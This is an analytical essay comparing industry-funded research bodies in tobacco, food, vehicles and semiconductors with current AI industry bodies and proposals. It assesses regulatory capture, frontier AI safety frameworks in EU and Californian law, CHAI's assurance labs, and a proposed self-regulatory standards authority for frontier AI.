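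The design looked respectable. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, Little's associate director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, which sugar companies formed in 1943 to fund research that supported their position.

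In 1958 the cigarette companies created a second organisation, the Tobacco Institute, to handle lobbying and publicity. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the research committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The council gave grants to scientists and left lobbying to the institute, so an official who applied the advocacy scale to the council alone would have placed it near the bottom.

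The US government sued the main cigarette manufacturers and both bodies under a racketeering law in September 1999. The trial began in September 2004, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the defendants had falsely denied and distorted the harms of smoking for decades, even though they acknowledged the evidence in internal documents. She upheld most of the government's fraud allegations. TobaccoTactics quotes her as calling the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

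The separation between research and lobbying failed in several ways. The same companies paid for both bodies. The research council did its own public relations, with newsletters and press releases, while the Tobacco Institute had a testing laboratory. Company lawyers were also involved in "special projects" at the council, which did not go through the advisory board's normal review. Some of these projects helped to develop scientists as court witnesses. Keeping lobbyists out of the council did not make its research independent, because the funders' lawyers helped to choose part of it.

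The council's ordinary grants are harder to judge. They went mostly to university scientists, many of whom did sound work on the biology of cancer and heart disease. Much of this work did not test whether cigarettes cause those diseases, so it could not produce the finding the companies feared. The companies could still cite their research spending as proof that they took the question seriously and that it remained open, which shows how a programme can mislead the public even when each study in it is honest.

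The companies argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that they had kept the 1954 pledges. That claim is defensible if the measure is money spent or papers published. But the advertisement had promised readers an answer about their own health, and the companies kept denying that answer long after they had reason to believe it.

Officials also helped the industry gain influence. When the National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, set out to develop a less harmful cigarette, it invited tobacco companies to join the planning committee because it assumed that they wanted safer products and had expertise the government lacked. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes this reasoning. The institute was right about the expertise but was guessing about the companies' motives, and the companies had strong reasons to encourage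 that guess. Agencies now give a similar reason for consulting AI developers.

A 1998 settlement between the companies and US states dissolved the council, the Tobacco Institute and a third body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. The council had lasted 44 years, 34 of them after the Surgeon General's report. Kessler's 2006 ruling barred the companies from re-creating the three bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described her sanctions as minor and reported that she blamed an appeals court ruling for limiting the penalties she could impose. Higher courts later left most of her decision in place.

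The committee served public relations from its first month, so it did not drift into that role. Officials looking only for a change in its behaviour would have found little.

### Food: the International Life Sciences Institute

Alex Malaspina, a Coca-Cola executive, founded the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) in 1978 and was its president until 2001. Industry gave it an endowment of $22 million. According to *Pushing partnerships* (Steele, Ruskin and Stuckler, 2020), it grew into a network of 18 bodies around the world, and in 2015 its members supplied $11.6 million of its $17.7 million income. Donors have included Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and the agricultural company Monsanto.

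ILSI is a 501(c)(3) charity with rules that look strict. Its charter reserves at least half the seats on each board for people from the public sector, who made up 62% of its global trustees in 2019. Its policies forbid lobbying. According to ILSI (2019), ILSI bodies may give officials facts within their expertise but may not propose policies or promote members' commercial interests.

A review published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in December 2016 first brought these rules into serious doubt. It concluded that official advice to limit sugar rested on weak evidence. ILSI had funded the review. In the original disclosure, the researchers stated that they had written their protocol and done the study independently of ILSI. The Associated Press then obtained emails in which ILSI had asked for revisions to the proposal, and the journal corrected the disclosure to say that ILSI had "reviewed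 and approved" the protocol's scope. One co-author had also not disclosed a $25,000 grant from Coca-Cola.

Bradley Johnston, a co-author of the review, told AP that the evidence on sugar could not support causal claims as firm as those about smoking and lung cancer, and that the methods behind the guidelines could be better. Both points are reasonable. The problem was that readers did not know how far a group funded by soft drink and sweet manufacturers had shaped the project.

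Mars, which makes M&M's and belonged to ILSI, publicly criticised the paper, although two of its executives had received emails about the project. In February 2018 it announced that it would leave ILSI by the end of the year. Matthias Berninger, its head of public affairs, said Mars did not want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mars Inc publishes science policy in bid to boost transparency* (2018). A sweet manufacturer has no obvious interest in defending limits on sugar, so its criticism counts for more than a campaign group's. But Mars was also trying to win back distrustful customers, and it left a food lobbying group at about the same time.

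Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?*, looked at how ILSI worked behind the scenes, using 17,163 pages of documents that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know had obtained through five public records requests. Two researchers read all the pages separately, compared their findings and looked for evidence against their conclusions. They concluded that ILSI's corporate members used it to promote their interests around the world.

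Much of their evidence comes from Malaspina's emails from 2014 and 2015. He called new US dietary guidelines "a real disaster" and urged colleagues to prepare a defence. He also looked for ways to reach Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization (WHO), and called her criticism of sugary drinks a serious threat to "our business". Barbara Bowman, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, suggested people who might help. She left the agency after the emails became public.

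ILSI replied that Malaspina had held no position there since 2001 and had been writing as a private citizen. This is a serious objection, because the original paper relies heavily on him and does not make clear when he left. But it does not cover all the evidence. Malaspina also talked with Michael Knowles, another former Coca-Cola executive and an ILSI trustee until 2016, about using outside organisations to defend products. Steele and colleagues add in a 2020 paper that ILSI and Coca-Cola were still giving a travel award in Malaspina's name long after he retired.

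ILSI was also right about the suspension of its Mexican branch in 2015, which came after the branch held a conference on sweeteners where speakers discussed taxes on soft drinks. Steele and colleagues had read the suspension as punishment for failing to promote the industry's message. ILSI then showed them minutes of a call in which a board committee treated the branch's conduct as lobbying or advocacy that broke ILSI's rules. According to ILSI, the branch had appeared to support repealing Mexico's tax on sugary drinks. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues published a correction in November 2019.

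The correction reverses one finding by showing that ILSI did enforce its ban on lobbying, against its members' commercial interest. ILSI reinstated the branch in 2016 only after changes to its board. But the episode also shows that a branch of a scientific charity had moved towards opposing a tax that would cost some of its funders money. The minutes are not public, so outsiders could not tell whether ILSI was enforcing its rule or punishing the branch until it chose to share them.

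U.S. Right to Know requested the emails of people it chose for their known ties to industry, and its director, Gary Ruskin, is one of the paper's authors. Steele and colleagues say they did not try to build a representative sample. The emails can show that some people saw ILSI as a tool for defending products, but not how much of its work fits that description. ILSI says it published more than 300 peer-reviewed papers in five years, some of which led to restrictions on industry.

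Some of the contested research was also probably correct, though an industry body can be right about a product and still choose its studies for commercial reasons. Malaspina congratulated two colleagues on studies that he said had shown the sweetener saccharin did not cause cancer and had led governments to lift their bans. In 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens.

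Evidence independent of Malaspina's emails comes from China. The Harvard anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that Coca-Cola, working through ILSI, had steered Chinese obesity policy towards exercise and away from diet, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Food industry lobby group ILSI rebrands (again) to duck critical news coverage*. The two heads of ILSI's Chinese branch also worked for China's disease control agency, and the BMJ (2019) reported that the branch had offices inside the agency. With this access, ILSI had little need to lobby in the usual sense, so its rule against lobbying did little to limit its influence.

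WHO became steadily more cautious about ILSI. In January 2006 its executive board barred ILSI from helping to set health standards because ILSI's members had a financial stake in the results, according to *Industry Association Barred From Influencing International Health Standards* (2006), a press release from NRDC, an environmental group that had campaigned for the decision. In a 2015 email, an ILSI director told members that WHO had decided to end official relations. WHO had proposed classifying ILSI as a private-sector body, a label the ILSI board found unacceptable.

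Nestlé left ILSI's regional and national branches in January 2020. Coca-Cola, whose executive had founded ILSI, ended its membership at every level a year later, according to Bloomberg's *Coca-Cola severs longtime ties with pro-sugar industry group* (2021). The North American branch renamed itself the Institute for the Advancement of Food and Nutrition Sciences (IAFNS), which it described in the press release *Leading Scientists Launch Institute For The Advancement Of Food And Nutrition Sciences* as part of "a natural evolution". The network has survived, and its European branch has a full programme of task forces planned for 2026 (ILSI Europe, 2025).

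### Vehicles: the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute began work in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency typically pays half of the institute's budget, and vehicle and engine manufacturers pay the other half. Twenty-eight companies contributed in 2000. An independent board governs the institute. One scientific committee plans and oversees research, and another reviews the results.

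Its hardest test came from two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults from 1982 to 1989 and found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted of the 50 cities with data on fine particles.

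In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the methods, and some demanded the raw data. The researchers could not publish it because they had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to its analysts. The EPA says that it, Congress and industry also asked for the reanalysis.

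The institute kept people with a stake in the answer out of the analysis at several stages. Its board appointed an expert panel, which chose the analysts through a competition. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa won. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions early on but did not do the analysis. A separate panel then reviewed the results, and the original researchers published their comments in the same volume.

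The team first audited a sample of the original records and re-ran the original calculations. It then tried other statistical models and added factors the first researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status. The figures below come from the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). A relative risk of 1.26 means a 26% higher death rate.

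| Study | Difference in fine particles between most and least polluted cities | Original relative risk | Reanalysed relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The two studies cover different ranges of pollution, so their relative risks are not directly comparable. If each extra microgram multiplies the risk by the same factor, as the statistical model assumes, the reanalysed figures imply that 10 extra micrograms raise the death rate by about 14% in the Six Cities data (1.28 to the power 10/18.6) and about 7% in the Cancer Society data (1.18 to the power 10/24.5). The reanalysis confirmed each study's result, but the estimated effect in the Six Cities data was still about twice that in the Cancer Society data.

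It also found weaknesses that opponents of the EPA's limits could use. The association between fine particles and deaths shrank when the analysts allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and shrank further when they included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data, it fell substantially when they accounted for the decline in pollution over time but stayed statistically significant. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths. An institute trying only to please the EPA could have given these results less prominence.

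The carmakers had paid half the institute's usual budget, yet its findings supported stricter rules. This is good but limited evidence of independence. The EPA, the institute's other main funder, had already relied on the two studies, so it wanted them confirmed. The new limits also affected power stations and factories, and the carmakers may have had less at stake than the cigarette companies had in research on smoking.

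Later work makes it less likely that the earlier result was luck. In 2009 the institute published a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society study, which confirmed the risk and suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than earlier estimated, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). In 2022 it published a study of 68.5 million older Americans that found higher death rates even where pollution was below the US limits, according to RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below*. The EPA was reviewing those limits at the time. The institute does not recommend a limit itself and leaves that decision to regulators.

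### Semiconductors: shared engineering and a separate trade association

American chip makers formed the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977 to represent them in Washington. In 1982 the association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which pools money from member companies to fund university research. The companies wanted new techniques and trained graduates, but a firm that paid for either alone could not be sure of keeping the benefit.

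SEMATECH followed in 1987, when Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips. Fourteen US companies shared its cost with the federal government, which contributed about $100 million a year through the Defense Department. Its engineers worked with equipment suppliers to improve chipmaking machines. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, was its first chief executive. SEMATECH stopped taking federal money in the mid-1990s.

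The trade association did most of the industry's political work. In 1985 it filed the trade complaint that helped bring about the 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan on chip prices and market access. It also campaigned for the public funding that created SEMATECH. This let the consortium stay out of most policy disputes, although it still needed Congress to approve its public funding each year.

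Some smaller chip makers complained that the government was subsidising their larger rivals through the consortium, and three founding members had left by the early 1990s. Economists also asked whether the consortium added to research or replaced it. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that members had cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. The cut could mean that members had stopped duplicating each other's work, which was part of the plan, but it also weakens the claim that public money increased total research spending.

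In the late 1980s, researchers and labour activists suspected that chemicals in chip factories were causing miscarriages. The trade association that lobbied for the industry, rather than either research body, paid the University of California, Davis, to investigate. In 1992 the university reported higher rates of miscarriage among women who worked in the fabrication rooms. The finding hurt the association's members, and companies then moved away from the suspected solvents.

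### What the four histories have in common

All four bodies did some useful science. The tobacco council paid for respectable biology, ILSI published hundreds of papers, the Health Effects Institute settled a dispute over data, and the chip makers trained engineers. A body's good research on other questions is therefore weak evidence that it will report honestly on the question that matters most to its funders.

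Each industry started its research body because its companies shared a problem. The tobacco companies faced evidence that their product killed people, and the chip makers faced foreign competition. This difference mattered more than the legal arrangements. Both industries separated research from lobbying, but accurate results helped the chip makers and threatened the tobacco companies' main business. Separation keeps lobbyists away from researchers but does not change which results the funders want.

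The Health Effects Institute separated its funders from the people who chose the analysts and those who checked the work, and its two main funders often wanted opposite answers. ILSI had some of these protections, including a board with a public-sector majority, but almost two thirds of its income in 2015 came from members with similar interests. Coca-Cola also chose which programmes to support. A public-sector trustee who knows that one donor pays for a programme may hesitate to change it.

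In the tobacco and food cases, outsiders learned what had happened from internal documents. Litigation exposed the cigarette companies' files, and public records laws exposed emails that ILSI's contacts had sent to state universities. Neither body's published work revealed how the body had chosen its studies.

### Famous scandals as a sample

Critics of the comparison with tobacco are right that four histories cannot show how often research bodies become corrupt. Suppose there are 100 industry research bodies, of which 10 are corrupt. Journalists and litigants expose eight of the corrupt ones, and historians write about those eight but only two of the 90 sound ones. Eight in ten of the bodies in the published histories will then be corrupt, although the true share is one in ten. The Semiconductor Research Corporation is far less famous than the tobacco committee, and many ordinary bodies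 have never been studied.

The known scandals can also understate how common misconduct is. Scandals become famous only after someone obtains the documents, and the tobacco committee kept much of its reputation for years before that happened. Some bodies with a good reputation today may be hiding similar documents. Successes such as the Health Effects Institute are also a selective sample, since people remember them because they worked.

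The histories still show that two safeguards can fail. The tobacco case shows that having a separate lobby doesn't guarantee independent research, and ILSI's branch in China shows that a ban on lobbying doesn't always prevent influence. These cases don't show that either safeguard usually fails.

### How far each case resembles AI

AI companies differ most from tobacco companies in what they admit. Cigarette makers denied a harm they acknowledged in their own documents, whereas leading AI developers say publicly that their products could cause catastrophes, and the Frontier Model Forum has asked the government for research that might embarrass its members. AI companies may also gain from exaggerating some risks, which cigarette makers never did. The two industries are more alike in organisation. Like the tobacco industry, the AI Alliance keeps research and advocacy in separate bodies, though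 outsiders hold half the seats on its research board, a larger share than the tobacco committee gave them.

Of the earlier bodies, ILSI is the most similar in form to the AI ones. Like the Partnership on AI, it was a charity with outsiders in at least half its board seats. Like the Forum, it said it did not lobby, and it worked closely with the agencies that wrote guidance in its field. But the Forum's known advice to officials is mostly in public letters under its own name, while ILSI's influence in China came through people who held posts in both ILSI and the government. An official who wants to know whether an AI body is becoming like ILSI should therefore check who holds posts in both the body and the government, as well as reading its letters.

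Shared safety tests, like the chip makers' shared engineering, save rivals from duplicating work. But a better chip-making machine helps every member that uses it, and any faults soon show up in the factory. A safety test can delay a member's product, and a weak test may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The semiconductor case is therefore a good guide to why AI companies cooperate, but not to whether they will report bad news.

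The Health Effects Institute gets half its budget from a regulator and half from industry, and none of the four AI bodies has that structure. The Partnership on AI comes nearest, because philanthropies supply almost half its income, but philanthropies do not write rules and have less reason than a regulator to demand an answer. Krewski's team could also count deaths over many years, while the worst harms that AI developers describe have not happened. Outside scientists could still re-run a developer's tests on its models if the developer gave them the same kind of access that Harvard gave the institute.

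## When an industry body's guidance becomes the rule

Cigarette and food companies tried to influence rules that officials wrote. An industry body can go further and supply the rule. Legislators may copy its guidance into law, an agency may endorse its tests, or the body may set standards and police its members. Critics of AI companies often call all of these arrangements regulatory capture, although some are better described as delegation.

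### Capture and delegation

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture more strictly than most people who use the word. An industry captures regulation when, through its own "intent and action", it consistently or repeatedly turns a law, or the way officials apply it, away from the public interest and towards its own. Under this definition, an official who favours an industry out of conviction, without any effort on the industry's part, has not been captured, even if they regulate badly.

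Anyone who alleges regulatory capture has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry pushed for that change and plausibly caused it. The first step is usually the hardest, because people disagree in good faith about how much delay a safety test justifies. That makes it easy to mistake a policy one dislikes for a captured one.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Suppose a testing rule would prevent 100 serious accidents a year, but industry pressure weakens it until it prevents only 40. The capture is weak because the public is still better off with the rule. If the weakened rule prevents no accidents and only keeps small rivals out of the market, the capture is strong, and the public would gain from abolishing the rule.

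Delegation means a government knowingly hands a task to a private body. Congress did this for stockbrokers in 1938, when it let their associations regulate members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Constitution limits such delegation. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set working hours for their competitors. Delegation can end in capture if the supervisor stops paying attention, but legislators can debate it openly beforehand and take the task back later.

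### Frontier AI frameworks in European and Californian law

Frontier AI frameworks, the written plans for testing powerful models and responding to danger, began as company policy. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, dates the first ones to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such plans. The Frontier Model Forum described the main components of a framework in a brief in November 2024 and published longer technical reports in 2025.

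The EU and California then gave the plans legal weight. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

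| | Forum's 2024 brief | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Severe risks to public safety and security | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes |
| Who sets the danger levels | The developer | The developer, within the code's criteria | The developer |
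| Outside testers | Left to the developer | Expected, with exceptions | The developer must describe how it uses them |
| Reporting serious incidents | No fixed deadline | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | None for leaving the code, but fines for breaching the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

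All three follow the same outline. A developer names the severe risks, sets the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, tests for them, adds safeguards and decides who inside the company is responsible. The EU code and SB 53 also let public authorities demand reports. The code commits its signatories not to release a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers.

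The timing makes it unlikely that either government simply copied the Forum. The first companies had published their plans more than a year before the Forum's brief, the Seoul commitments already contained most of the outline, and the first draft of the EU code appeared in November 2024, only days after the brief. The resemblance more likely comes from a common source, the companies' own early frameworks. The code's section on harmful manipulation also has no close counterpart in the Forum's work, which concentrates on weapons and hacking.

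The wording of SB 53 shows some signs of the Forum's influence. As late as July 2025, the bill required a "safety and security protocol", the term from SB 1047. The final law uses "frontier AI framework", the name under which the Forum had been publishing its reports that year. Legislators could have picked up the term elsewhere, and changing it matters much less than changing what the law requires.

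Another clause in SB 53 may matter more in future. It requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum exists partly to identify such practices. If its six members agree on a new way to test for biological risk, each can cite the agreement as industry consensus, even though California's legislature never voted on the test. The law doesn't require developers to follow any particular body's guidance, so the Forum's practices would become the expected standard only if regulators and courts accepted them.

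SB 53 also lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, so a vague framework leaves the state little to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so its standards are probably demanding, but anyone can check the published frameworks for numerical thresholds.

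A legislator who wants a company to plan for disasters could reasonably start from the plans that companies already have, so the resemblance alone does not amount to capture. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo on the website of an Oxford University research group, compares the frameworks of five Forum members with international risk management standards, which codify practices that other industries developed over decades. If governments had started from those older standards, they might have asked for more outside checking.

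The defeat of SB 1047 would make a stronger case for capture. That bill would have required outside audits, and companies campaigned openly against it. SB 53, the law that replaced it, does not require outside audits and relies mainly on disclosure. But Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and a group of academics he then convened also recommended transparency. Since California had no such law before SB 53, this would be weak capture at most.

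Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) calls for a federally supervised "frontier AI regulatory organization" that could base its safety rules partly on guidelines from bodies like the Forum. Google has a seat on the Forum's board, so it would help write guidelines that could later bind it and its competitors.

*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, published in Tech Policy Press, objected that Google was "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Google's paper partly supports this criticism, because it reserves the new regulator for the most advanced models and says that ordinary chatbots need no new regulatory regime. It does ask Congress for some specific laws, such as protections for children.

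### The Coalition for Health AI and the assurance labs

CHAI took the second route, endorsement by an agency. In the medical journal *JAMA* at the end of 2023, its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs". A company selling software that detects heart failure, for example, would submit it to a lab, which would test it on patient records the company had never seen. Hospitals could read the results before buying. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs across the country, so that the records would reflect different populations.

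The idea suited the Biden administration because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few staff to check every product. When CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, two federal health officials joined its board as non-voting members: Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, and an FDA official. Both left in July. In September the deputy health secretary announced that the government would launch a national network of labs. According to Fierce Healthcare, Anderson said at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant.

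The government never gave the labs any legal role. In a plan published days before Donald Trump took office, the health department cited the *JAMA* proposal and said it might consider rules to encourage such arrangements. In October 2024, CHAI's members had not settled who would pay for testing or how a lab would disclose conflicts of interest, and about 80 of them discussed both questions at a meeting that month. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

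Republican members of Congress were the first to accuse CHAI of attempted regulatory capture. At a House hearing, Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that large technology companies had founded CHAI and that the Mayo Clinic, which employed some of its leaders, had more than 200 AI systems in use. She saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". In late 2024 she and three colleagues asked the health department to withdraw its support, Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They were especially worried that companies would pay fees to labs made up of their competitors.

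That worry had a basis. John Halamka, who runs Mayo's technology platform, had said that Mayo's lab tested both commercial algorithms and ones Mayo developed. A start-up could therefore have needed a good result from an organisation that made a rival product. Even an honest lab would learn a great deal about its competitors' software.

Criticism of CHAI grew much harsher in October 2025. In the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, wrote that the previous administration had given CHAI "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". They said this went beyond regulatory capture to outsourcing regulation, and told CHAI to advise and educate instead. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called CHAI a "cartel".

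Anderson defended CHAI, telling Fierce Healthcare that it had engaged with government only when asked. He said the Trump administration had requested several meetings and that he had attended a White House event in July 2025. The article surprised him. He also argued that CHAI connected officials with doctors, nurses and start-ups they needed to hear from.

Carpenter and Moss's tests for regulatory capture favour the coalition, because no federal rule required companies to use a CHAI lab and so there was no regulation to direct away from the public interest. O'Neill and Makary were also attacking a plan that CHAI had dropped months earlier. The evidence fits an attempted delegation better than capture, since the health department openly discussed handing a task to private labs. But the critics were right that the design was poor. Officials praised it in public before anybody had explained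 how a lab would handle a competitor's product.

The accusation of capture didn't end the labs either. Anderson said the idea collapsed around the beginning of 2025, as he learned that hospitals needed help more urgently after buying AI than before. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to monitor a handful of models. CHAI turned to monitoring and recommended companies that sell it as a service, but did not announce the change until June 2025. Anderson now calls the labs a misstep, but that month he still insisted they were "not dead".

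The officials' criticism led Microsoft and Amazon to leave CHAI, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, stepped down from its board. Federal endorsement had been one of the main reasons to belong, but a new administration could make it a liability within months. CHAI's opponents had financial interests too. The venture capital firm a16z, one of the loudest critics, invests in start-ups whose products the labs would have evaluated. Removing CHAI left hospitals with less protection against bad software, which benefits the companies that sell it.

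### A standards authority for frontier AI

Self-regulation is the most direct route. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced models. Under his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would decide which models count as "frontier", design tests for dangerous abilities and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on the most sensitive ones. Industry would provide most of the funding.

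Companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, companies would have to pass them to sell a frontier model in the United States. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger justified it. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year and wanted independent experts to hold most of the board seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

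The companies had practical reasons to want a fixed procedure. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model from the first day.

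#### The broker regulator as a model

Hassabis took his model from the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. The SEC has to approve most of its rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

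FINRA's record is mixed, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA can also label a firm "restricted" to warn investors. SLCG, a consultancy that advises lawyers in securities cases, found that FINRA had labelled no firms in the first year it had this power, while SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG's clients can profit from securities disputes, but its method relied on public information about complaints and expelled brokers.

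A body that tests AI models would have a harder job, as three policy experts, two of them former senior AI officials in the US government, explained in July 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Tests for dangerous abilities are still immature, and a model may change after it passes. Companies currently choose what outside testers may see. The body would also hold secrets that foreign spies want.

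The experts also compared industry funding with that of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms selling the bonds they rated. Many of those ratings proved far too generous in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public members more board seats than industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The experts would therefore have companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever defines "safe". Companies would still have influence through their staff's expertise, but they could no longer punish a strict definition by cutting the budget.

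Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, objected to the voluntary start. He asked for a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory, and for independent audits of whether companies passed. The history of the American power grid supports his objection. Electricity companies formed a reliability council after a large blackout in 1965, but its standards stayed voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after another blackout cut off about 50 million people.

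#### From a federal plan to a private one

The federal version seemed close in July 2026. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI standards body under the SEC. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed Hassabis's idea, and even David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, saw merit in it. The SEC was an odd supervisor for biological and cyber risks, but it already had the legal power to oversee such bodies, while a different agency would probably have needed an act of Congress.

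The plan then stalled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of a story first reported by *The Information*, the White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

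Its planned work covers support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and a system for accrediting auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. Stan reported that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

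Names under discussion for senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises the government's testing centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano is a respected safety researcher, but an authority meant to judge OpenAI's models would need to explain how he would keep his roles apart.

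Membership is the most contested part. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessment, but if their models became powerful enough, the authority's rules could later reach them, and they would have to follow standards their competitors had written. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer of competing models, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He disputed who should write the guardrails for AI but not the need for them.

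Other critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough, and Nick Clegg, who had spoken for Meta when it launched the AI Alliance, has also criticised it. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told *The Information* that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry. The loss of federal oversight strengthens this objection. Hassabis had proposed delegation, in which an agency could overrule the industry, but the companies are now planning a private agreement that no agency supervises.

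#### The antitrust lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. Six days later four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of others. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow their work, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

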